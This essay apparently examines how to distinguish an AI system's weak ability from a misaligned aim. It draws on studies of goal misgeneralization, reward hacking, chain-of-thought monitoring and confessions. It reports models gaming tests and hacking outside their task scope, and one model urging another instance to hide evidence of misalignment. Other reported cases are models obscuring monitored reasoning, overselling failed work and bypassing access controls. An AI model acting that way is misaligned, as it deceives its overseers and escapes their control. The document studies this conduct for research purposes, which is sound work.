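Hindsight is less of a problem for judging what a model could do than for judging what people wanted. If someone finds a prompt today that gets a 2021 model to solve a problem it used to fail, and the prompt doesn't give the answer away, then the model's weights already gave it the ability in 2021. It may still be unfair to blame the developers for not knowing.

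Sometimes a model recognises during the task, not just in hindsight, that a shortcut is unintended. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that other agents were using the exploit, and concluded that they should continue. If the task was impossible, lack of ability explains why the agent didn't complete it, but not the hacking, because the agent could have stopped and reported that it was stuck.

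## Which behavioural tests separate weak ability from a different aim?

A score can't separate weak ability from a different aim, because two different rules can get the same score. The shortcut that ignores the last entry is right on 80% of random lists of ten. Another program could look for the second-largest number in the whole list but put any two numbers that differ by less than about 0.1 in an arbitrary order, which is wrong half the time. It would also be right on about 80% of lists of ten Gaussian numbers.

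### Where the errors fall

The comparer errs only on near ties, when the second-largest number is within about 0.1 of the largest or the third-largest. About a third of random lists contain a near tie. The shortcut errs whenever the last number is among the top two, however far apart the numbers are. The order of a random list is unrelated to the gaps between its numbers, so only about a third of the shortcut's errors fall on near ties. If a network's first ten errors are all near ties, it is very unlikely to be using the shortcut, which would produce that pattern less than once in 10,000 tries.

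Experimenters can check language models in a similar way by varying task difficulty. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B steer through a grid with walls towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It made a best possible move 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 grids but only 78.7% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. Its accuracy also fell from 100% in grids without walls to 66.6% in mazes. Weak ability would produce this pattern of errors increasing with difficulty.

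They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the task equally hard, and the model did about equally well. This is some evidence against an aim such as "move right", which would make a grid easier or harder depending on which way it faces. But if the starts and goals were already in random places, an agent with that aim would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and its average might not change.

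The pattern of errors only helps if we know which errors weak ability would cause. A network that reads a list one number at a time might gradually lose information about the early ones. It would then make more errors when one of the two largest numbers came first, but so would a network using a shortcut that skips the first entry. Even errors on near ties don't prove imprecision, because a network that aims at a slightly biased comparison makes the same errors.

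### Lists on which the tasks disagree

An experimenter doesn't have to wait for errors and can choose lists on which the two explanations predict different scores.

| Lists of ten | Imprecise comparer | Shortcut that ignores the last entry |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 80% | 80% |
| One of the top two numbers always last | about 80% | 0% |
| One of the top two numbers never last | about 80% | 100% |
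| Top three numbers more than 0.1 apart | 100% | 80% |

A network has seen many lists like those in the second row during training, because one random list in five ends with one of its two largest numbers. Unfamiliar inputs therefore can't explain a score of 0%.

We still can't tell from a score of 0% why the last entry has no effect. The network may be unable to detect it, for instance because its output depends only on neurons that receive each number one step late. Or the hidden neurons may store the last number while the output weights cancel it out. Someone who always leaves out the last of ten spoken numbers might likewise have missed it or decided that it didn't count, but we could ask them to repeat it, which we can't do with the network.

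The network's ten scores reveal a little more than its answer does. If we change only the last number and any score changes, that number affects the network's computation. If no score changes, the cause could still be either weak ability or a different aim. More training could show how easily the network learns to use the last number, but the training itself might create that ability.

This kind of test also covers only the tasks that someone has thought of. A network that passes on every list in the table could be following a third rule that gives the same answers as the intended task on those lists.

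### An easier version of the task

If a model fails because a task is too hard for it, it should succeed when the task gets easier. A reader of ARC's post tested this on the network with 432 weights by setting all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero, and reported in a comment thread that accuracy rose from 95.3% to 100%. The result is unreviewed. It also probably leaves out the about 1% of lists whose second-largest number is negative, because the zeros would then be larger than that number and change the right answer.

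If the result holds up, it suggests that the network can compare two numbers and report the position of the smaller one wherever they appear, but that the other eight numbers interfere. That sounds like weak ability. The result also counts against some shortcuts, which would fail on the simplified lists too. A network that ignored the last entry would still be wrong whenever one of the two remaining numbers was last. A network that chose the position just after the largest number would be correct only when the second-largest was there, which happens on one list in ten.

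But simplifying a task can also remove the differences between tasks. When only two positive numbers remain, "the second-largest number" and "the smallest number above zero" have the same answer. Here the score on full lists rules out the smallest-number task, because a network doing that task would rarely find the second-largest of ten numbers. Other rules may still agree with the intended task on every simplified list and on 95.3% of full ones. The network's perfect score on simplified lists therefore doesn't show whether its errors on full lists come from failing at the intended task or from following such a rule.

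### A skill that survives a change of goal

The CoinRun experiments test for a wrong goal more directly, by checking whether an agent that runs past the moved coin still plays skilfully. Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often it would get the coin if the coin were invisible to it. The real agent got the coin more often than that, even when it had only ever seen coins at the end of a level, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour to some extent.

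An agent that survives longer will come across more coins whatever its aim, so a comparison of this kind has to hold the agent's skill constant. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent outperformed its baseline by 3.63% when the coin had moved. The paper suggests that this agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the original agent was heading for it or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. The agent had been trained with a critic, a network that guides learning by estimating future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent's movements fit "move right" while the critic's estimates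 fit "get to the wall", so there is no single answer to what the system as a whole had learned to value.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the experimenters then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had competently followed colour rather than shape. Whether this is an objective failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and training had never distinguished the two.

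Agents can also pursue something that was once useful as a means to a reward. In a game called Keys and Chests, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game chasing the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

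Arghal and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in GPT-OSS-20B, which they had given verbal instructions but not trained on the game. When they placed a key in grids with no door to unlock, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Up to half of all possible moves in an open grid bring an agent closer to any given square, so the 75% is less striking than it looks. Better evidence that the key attracted the model is that, when two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time.

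The mix of training levels affects which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which coins were placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese within a region in the top right corner, it still used location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

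They also tested their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on paths of known types in a small grid. For a policy that went to the goal's old location, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else. The formula classified both correctly, but the incompetent policy was easy to classify because of its random moves. A policy that headed for the right square but always got stuck in the same corner could look as though it was aiming for the corner.

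A network given lists can do the equivalent of running skilfully to the wrong place by correctly answering a different question. The network that ignores the last entry always finds the second-largest of the first nine numbers, whereas the imprecise comparer's errors don't fit any other simple question as well. The first network therefore looks competent but with a different aim. Its answers can't confirm this, because a network that tried to use all ten numbers but couldn't register the last would give exactly the same ones.

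### Abilities that a model doesn't use

Another approach is to estimate how well a model could do and compare that with how well it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

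where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score of random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

In one of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. To find out how well the model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured equally well while building a tower. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17.4 cm and the model's towers average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

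Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. The researchers checked whether the longer text of the larger task explained the drop and concluded that it didn't.

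A low score is evidence that the model had abilities it didn't use, which makes weak ability a poor explanation for the failure. It is weaker evidence of a different aim. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, goals that would compete with careful measuring. The model could also skip measurements out of a habit that serves no goal. And if a model can do each part of a task but can't see how the parts fit together, it lacks an ability that the separate tests don't measure. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though on some tasks they needed a nudge to look beyond their first guess.

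The network with 432 weights shows how the choice of subtask can mislead. Suppose we take the simplified lists, with all but two numbers set to zero, as the test of what it can do. It would then be able to score 100%, it actually scores 95.3%, and random choices score 10%:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{95.3 - 10}{100 - 10} \approx 0.95$$

By this measure the network isn't quite using its full ability. But the full task also requires it to keep eight other numbers from interfering, which the simplified lists don't test, so weak ability could explain all of the missing 5%.

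In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, William_S proposed inferring a reward and counting the training steps a fresh system needs to match the original. This avoids subtasks, and William_S wanted a measure of competence that depends less on human judgement. The method would handle some cases well. A device that always answers "position 2" is perfect by the reward "choose position 2", but a new network would learn this almost at once, so the device would count as barely competent. The shortcut that ignores the last entry would take much longer to learn, so it would count as skilled.

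But we have to infer the reward first, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits any reward if we can choose any planner. For the imprecise comparer, we could infer the reward "find the second-largest number" and train the new network until it reaches 80%. We could also infer a reward for the comparer's exact answers, including its errors, and train the new network to reproduce them all. Reproducing them would probably take far more steps, so the comparer would appear more competent if we treated its mistakes as intentional.

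### Systematic and random errors

When a model's answers involve chance, an experimenter can repeat the same question and see whether the errors repeat too. Hägele and colleagues, whose *The Hot Mess of AI* separates error into bias and variance, call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}}$$

A value of 0 means the errors are all consistent, and 1 means they are all scatter. Besides the Qwen3 models, the researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For programming, they recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing them all.

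Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent when models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with reasoning of above-median length were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were more scattered. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Averaging is therefore a useful test. If most of a model's attempts at a question are right, the model can answer it, and an occasional wrong answer is not a sign of a different aim.

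In a separate experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, every training example came from a program with the right target, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

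*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the interpretation of these results, arguing that a long chain of reasoning can make more possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter might then come more from the questions than from the models. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about how models fail in general.

RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to the word "incoherence" because a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, and so is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted this, and another co-author suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency". A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* had argued that a fixed response to a stimulus, such as a thermostat's,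 looks like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of situations. We therefore have to change the question as well as repeat it to find out whether a consistent error reflects a goal.

RobertM also complained that the paper leaves out models that hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, so its errors would count as bias. But a consistent goal doesn't always produce consistent answers. Suppose a model always identifies the second-largest of ten numbers and then outputs one of the other nine positions at random. If we write each answer as a list of ten digits, with a 1 at the chosen position and 0 elsewhere, and measure squared distances, then

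$$\text{Bias}^2 = 1 + 9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 1.11,\qquad \text{Variance} = 9\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\approx 0.89$$

and its error-incoherence is 44%. A model that guesses at random among all ten positions has an error-incoherence of 50%. The first model avoids the right answer every single time, yet by this measure it looks much like one that has no idea.

The opposite mistake is to read a goal into a consistent error. In the replies to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein responded to the complaint that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a lack of propensity. He found the distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can cause a propensity. That is reasonable if "propensity" just means what a model tends to do. But a network that can't register the last entry then has the same bias as one that registers it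 and leaves it out, and only the second could be said to disregard it. The paper splits bias further:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

$\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the average departure of the model's behaviour from the training objective, and $\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the departure of the training objective from what the designers intended. $\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ includes both a wrong goal picked up in training and a blind spot.

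Models may often be mistaken about their surroundings. Arghal and colleagues used the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B to reconstruct a rough version of the model's map of its own position, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal moves would have been optimal if that map had been correct. Those moves could have been sensible steps towards the right goal, based on a mistaken map.

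The forum post *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two further tests for language-model agents but reports no results from them. The first takes a run that ended badly and repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision that caused the failure. If the error disappears, the author concludes that the agent had lost track of the instruction. The second test gives the agent a way to ask for more information. If the agent asks and then avoids the error, it could reason about the danger but hadn't looked for it. The author attributes failures that persist in both tests to the agent's values, and expects few of them.

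Repeating an instruction reminds the agent of it but also gives it more weight. An agent that remembered the instruction but was prioritising something else might now obey, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten. An agent that can't understand the instruction would fail whether or not the instruction was repeated, and the experimenter would wrongly blame its values.

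## Do language models that take shortcuts know that the shortcut was not wanted?

After taking a shortcut, a language model can often say that the user wouldn't have wanted it, which a network with 432 weights can't do. It is harder to show that the model knew this when it acted. Evaluators call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by a method the people who set the task did not intend.

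METR published an early test of this question in June 2025, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints it. METR ran one task with five different prompts and counted how often the attempts involved reward hacking. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and did not change when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a longer request to avoid shortcuts because researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease. The rate was highest, at 95%, when METR asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

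If the model had hacked only because it didn't know that shortcuts were unwelcome, these requests should have helped more. But it still had to decide which methods counted as cheating or as intended, and it may have seen its own method as a clever optimisation. The differences between prompts may also be partly chance. If METR made 20 attempts per prompt, which would fit the round percentages, 80% and 95% are only three attempts apart.

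Newer models have behaved similarly. Rogero cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

In a joint experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards, then tested it where these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and increasingly so as its training progressed. If the fine-tuning gave o3 those beliefs, ignorance of what people wanted can't explain its choices.

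### What models write while they work

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is better evidence of what a model knew at the time than anything it says later. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote "we could fudge" and "Let's hack" during training. Programmers call any quick fix a hack, so that word alone doesn't show that a model knew its shortcut was unwanted, but "fudge" is harder to interpret innocently.

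Other models justify their shortcuts. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes to suggest that models often present their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model could write the same rationale because it sincerely believes it, and so doesn't know that the shortcut is unwanted, or because it recognises that the shortcut needs an excuse.

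A chain of thought can also leave things out. In tests described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR gave models clues to the answers. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one. A complicated shortcut is therefore likely to show up in the chain of thought, but a simple one may not. Evidence that a model used a clue also doesn't show whether it thought it was allowed to.

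Training can make this evidence unreliable. Rogero reports that when developers include such monitoring in the training signal, models may obscure their written reasoning and keep hacking. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had not trained against the chain of thought.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealment is better evidence of knowledge than a later admission, because a model has little reason to hide something unless it already expects someone to object. But the model might expect a monitoring program to object without having any view about what the user wants.

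### What a later confession shows

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to report its own violations. Most of the training used ordinary tasks. In a quarter of cases, GPT-5 did a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy, and the researchers trained this "confession" instead of the work.

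According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time in stress tests. In one example, which The Decoder calls classic reward hacking, the model was supposed to count but instead put wrong numbers, such as "(12)", after its sentences. Its confession read: "The assistant made an attempt but failed to actually satisfy the counts."

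Taken literally, that sentence describes a capability failure. The confession is accurate about the counts being wrong, but it doesn't show why they are wrong, because a model could describe the result as a failed attempt whether it had tried to count and failed or had made the numbers up.

A model that answers questions about its work can read the earlier exchange and judge it much as another reader would, so it may first notice the violation when someone asks. Researchers could check this by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and saying that someone else did the work. If the copy recognises the shortcut just as often, the original model's confession shows only that it can recognise the shortcut. That ability is still relevant, because the Codex definition of misalignment depends on whether a model can distinguish what the user wants and doesn't require the model to have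 thought about this while working.

Asking a model whether it took an unwanted shortcut may also prompt it to say yes. Experimenters should therefore ask models that did the task honestly too, to see how often they confess to something they didn't do. Finding that models rarely hide violations doesn't rule out false confessions.

The Decoder reports that as the model got better at fooling a weak judge with its main answers, its confessions became more accurate. The model evidently learned to recognise violations without learning to avoid them. Asking the model just before it acts would give better evidence of what it knows at that moment, but the question might change what it does.

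### When the honest task is impossible

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists of programming tasks that a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, both of which use tests to check a model's code. Zhong and colleagues altered these tests to contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 4 to 5. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a copy that contradicted it. They told models to give the written instructions priority over the tests, so a model that passed must have departed from the instructions.

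For the software repairs, the researchers also checked that the known correct solution failed the altered tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed the tests on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

The pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% when told to follow the description and leave the tests unmodified. When a stricter prompt told them to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to tailor their code to pass, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

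GPT-5 could therefore follow the stricter prompt, so its high rate under the looser one probably isn't because it couldn't notice the contradiction. It may have been unsure what the user wanted, since the looser prompt didn't say what to do if the tests and the description disagreed, and programmers often treat tests as a more precise statement of what code should do. Uncertainty is a much weaker explanation for the software repairs, where GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks even with strict guidance, compared with 66% under a looser prompt.

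No model could pass these tasks honestly, so the right response was to report the problem. But in the standard set-up, models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback about failed tests. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So most of GPT-5's shortcuts on these tasks depended on having no accepted way to give up. The original 54% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 would cheat on a task it could complete honestly.

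The rates also depend on ability, because a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The researchers suggest that a model needs time to understand complicated software even to take a shortcut through it.

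Even when a model passes an altered test, it isn't always clear what the model understood. One task was to fix Django, a widely used web framework, so that it would use the current names of two database settings instead of outdated ones. To pass the altered test, however, the code had to give the outdated setting priority if both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was preserving compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had deliberately made up this justification or had misunderstood the task.

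### When an honest route is open

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested models on games that could be won honestly, such as Wordle. They also planted shortcuts, including a hidden file with the answer, and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. Most of the five models they studied in detail hacked more often as the games got harder. This is compatible with ImpossibleBench's earlier finding of less cheating on harder tasks, because a harder game doesn't make the answer file harder to open, whereas more complicated software can make the shortcut harder too.

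A model that opens the file once may only be exploring, but in runs of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, models that had opened it once almost always did so again, when they already knew what it contained. The runs in which Roth and colleagues explicitly prohibited hacking are better evidence on whether models knew they weren't supposed to open it. The prohibition made hacking less common, but models still did it sometimes.

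Whether an action is a shortcut or good work can depend on what a person wants from it. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repairs. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution may satisfy someone who wants a bug fixed, but not someone who is measuring programming ability.

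### One model, three time horizons

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the classification of shortcuts can matter. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

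| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and shorter than Claude Mythos's. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

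A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is

$$\frac{3}{10}\ \text{(failures)},\qquad \frac{3}{6}\ \text{(discarded)},\qquad \frac{7}{10}\ \text{(successes)}$$

The time horizon is the length at which the success rate is one half, so these results put it below, at and above 20 hours, respectively.

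Counting cheating as failure accurately measures honest problem-solving only if the model couldn't have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly, and counting it as success is accurate only if it could have. Discarding the runs is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks.

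We usually can't tell from a run with cheating which assumption is right, because the model never finishes the honest attempt. METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced more honest attempts to measure. Based on other evidence, benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

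### Recognising the task and carrying it out

Two studies from 2026 score whether a model recognizes a task separately from whether it can carry it out. Both call this recognition "task alignment", but they test different things.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal can tell which instructions belong to their task. They removed necessary information from each request and put it somewhere the agent would normally look, such as a file. They put an unrelated instruction, called a distractor, next to this cue. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. The cue described the damage and gave the number of records, while the distractor was an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version.

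They calculated task alignment, $T$, as

$$T = U \times R$$

$U$ is how often an agent completes the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can complete with full instructions. $R$ is how often it leaves the distractor alone after seeing it. Four of the ten agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Original tasks completed | $U$ | $R$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
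| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at completing tasks but usually also did the unrelated work. In the database example, it wrote that the task "also requires" saving the kernel version, and Gemini called this a "secondary task". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the instruction because it hadn't come from the user. If these remarks accurately reflect their reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini didn't know that the extra work was unwanted.

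Agents also rejected distractors more often when the distractors were less related to the task. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, rejected 88% of unrelated distractors but only 50% of closely related ones. Here again, the agents seem to have misjudged relevance. This result is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because following a distractor didn't help the agents complete their tasks.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied whether an assistant can find out which task a user has in mind when the request is vague. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of decisions by an agent that can't see everything relevant, which here is the intended task. A language model played the user. For example, it might first ask for something to keep a child busy when the intended purchase was a toy excavator. The assistant could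 ask questions before it chose to start work. After each turn, the assistant ranked 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list wouldn't influence its questions.

When the assistants decided to start, they ranked the intended task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for terminal tasks, averaged over 14 models. Random guessing would give about 7%.

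Dai and colleagues then examined why some models ranked the intended task higher than others did. Ability on fully specified tasks explained 43% of the variance between models for professional work and 50% for terminal tasks. A component unrelated to that ability explained 39% in both. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 models, and the evidence for the separate component was weaker for professional work. The shopping results also support distinguishing the ability to do a task from the ability to identify the intended one. All the models scored between 81% and 88% when told what to buy, but they differed greatly in how well they identified the right product. On a scale from 0 for ranking it last to 1 for ranking it first, their averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

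The separate component may still be an ability, such as skill at asking questions. In a smaller test with five products, human assistants identified the right product in 48% of sessions, while the best model did so in 36.9%. Models could often work out what the user wanted once a human had asked the questions. Their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read the human assistants' conversations instead of their own.

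GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns. It may have been bad at asking questions, or training may have given it a habit of answering quickly. Either way, it could act without knowing which task the user wanted, even though it might have found out by asking more questions.

Further training with reinforcement learning helped a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, mainly to recognise its own uncertainty. The share of cases in which it identified the right product rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, while the share in which it was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 18.8%.

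### Error and intent in real incidents

Outside experiments, there is often no agreed record of what the user wanted. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X, and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but its scheming-related incidents include some that were only covert or only misaligned.

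Shaffer Shane and colleagues' broadest category of misalignment is a single action that conflicts with the user's intentions or company policy. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file could fit this category without knowing it had done anything unwanted. The researchers included only incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 on their rubric, which they treat as clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. That related behaviour includes misalignment without concealment, so the total of 698 incidents is not a count of intentional violations.

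Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater interest in the subject seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but wider use of agents might. The sample also depends on what people choose to post, and they may be more likely to share behaviour that looks sinister than an ordinary mistake. A screenshot can omit an earlier instruction that would explain what the agent did.

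Similar problems affect larger collections of programming sessions. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce looked for "overselling", defined as lying about whether a task had succeeded, and for agents weakening review or monitoring. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained severe cases. But a false report of success is a lie only if the model knew the work had failed. If the transcript shows failed tests just before the model claims success, a mistake is less likely, though the model could still have misread the results.

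Mavali and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI in which a coding agent on a legitimate task received an "Access is denied" error. It inferred that security controls might be blocking it and tried to bypass them. OpenAI expected it to accept the refusal and look for an alternative. The agent probably understood what it was facing, but it may have thought that the control was blocking it by mistake, like a new employee whose pass doesn't open the office door. If so, it misjudged what OpenAI wanted, but the damage would look the same as if it had known the bypass was unwanted.

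## What does looking inside the model add?

If a network ignores the last number in every list, its answers can't show whether it never stored that number or stored it but didn't use it, but its weights can. In ARC's 432-weight network, neurons 2 and 4 together hold a running maximum. After both (9, 3, 5) and (9, 3, 1), neuron 2 holds 9 and neuron 4 holds 0. The right answer is position 2 for the first list and position 1 for the second, so a network whose scores depended only on these two neurons couldn't get both right, whatever its output weights.

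Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, so it ends at 4 on (9, 3, 5) and at 8 on (9, 3, 1). If its output weights were zero, the network would still represent the difference between the two lists but would not use it.

To show that a network represents the right answer but fails to output it, we would need to find an internal state that tracks the right answer even when the output is wrong, and a later step that turns that state into the wrong output. The hand-built two-number network with reversed output signs is about as clear a case as possible, because only its output weights are wrong.

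### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

Researchers often look for such a state by training a decoder, or probe, which is a small program that reads hidden values and predicts some fact from them. In the two-number network, we can work one out by hand. Using the earlier rules for its hidden values $u$ and $v$, suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1.5 (invented figures). On (1.0000, 1.0002) the network ends with

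$$u = 1.0002 - 0.5 = 0.5002,\qquad v = 1.5 - 1.0002 = 0.4998$$

If the output weights give $v$ slightly more influence than $u$, say 1.002 to 1, the network wrongly answers position 1. But a decoder that compares $u$ with $v$ directly gets the right answer, because $u - v$ is exactly twice $x_1 - x_0$. It would be right on every near tie between positive numbers.

So this network contains a right answer that it doesn't output. But the input list contains the answer in the same sense, since anyone can compare 1.0000 with 1.0002. A decoder's success means little if it could do equally well on the raw input. Success would mean more on lists of ten, because a decoder that only adds up weighted numbers can't reliably find the second-largest number in a raw list.

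A decoder can also pick up something other than the fact it is supposed to detect. A commenter on Christiano's post *Returning to ARC* (2026) had trained a probe on statements about whether one equation implies another. The probe worked well within one style of wording, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on other wordings with similar meanings. The result is unreviewed, but we would expect it if the probe had learned features of the wording.

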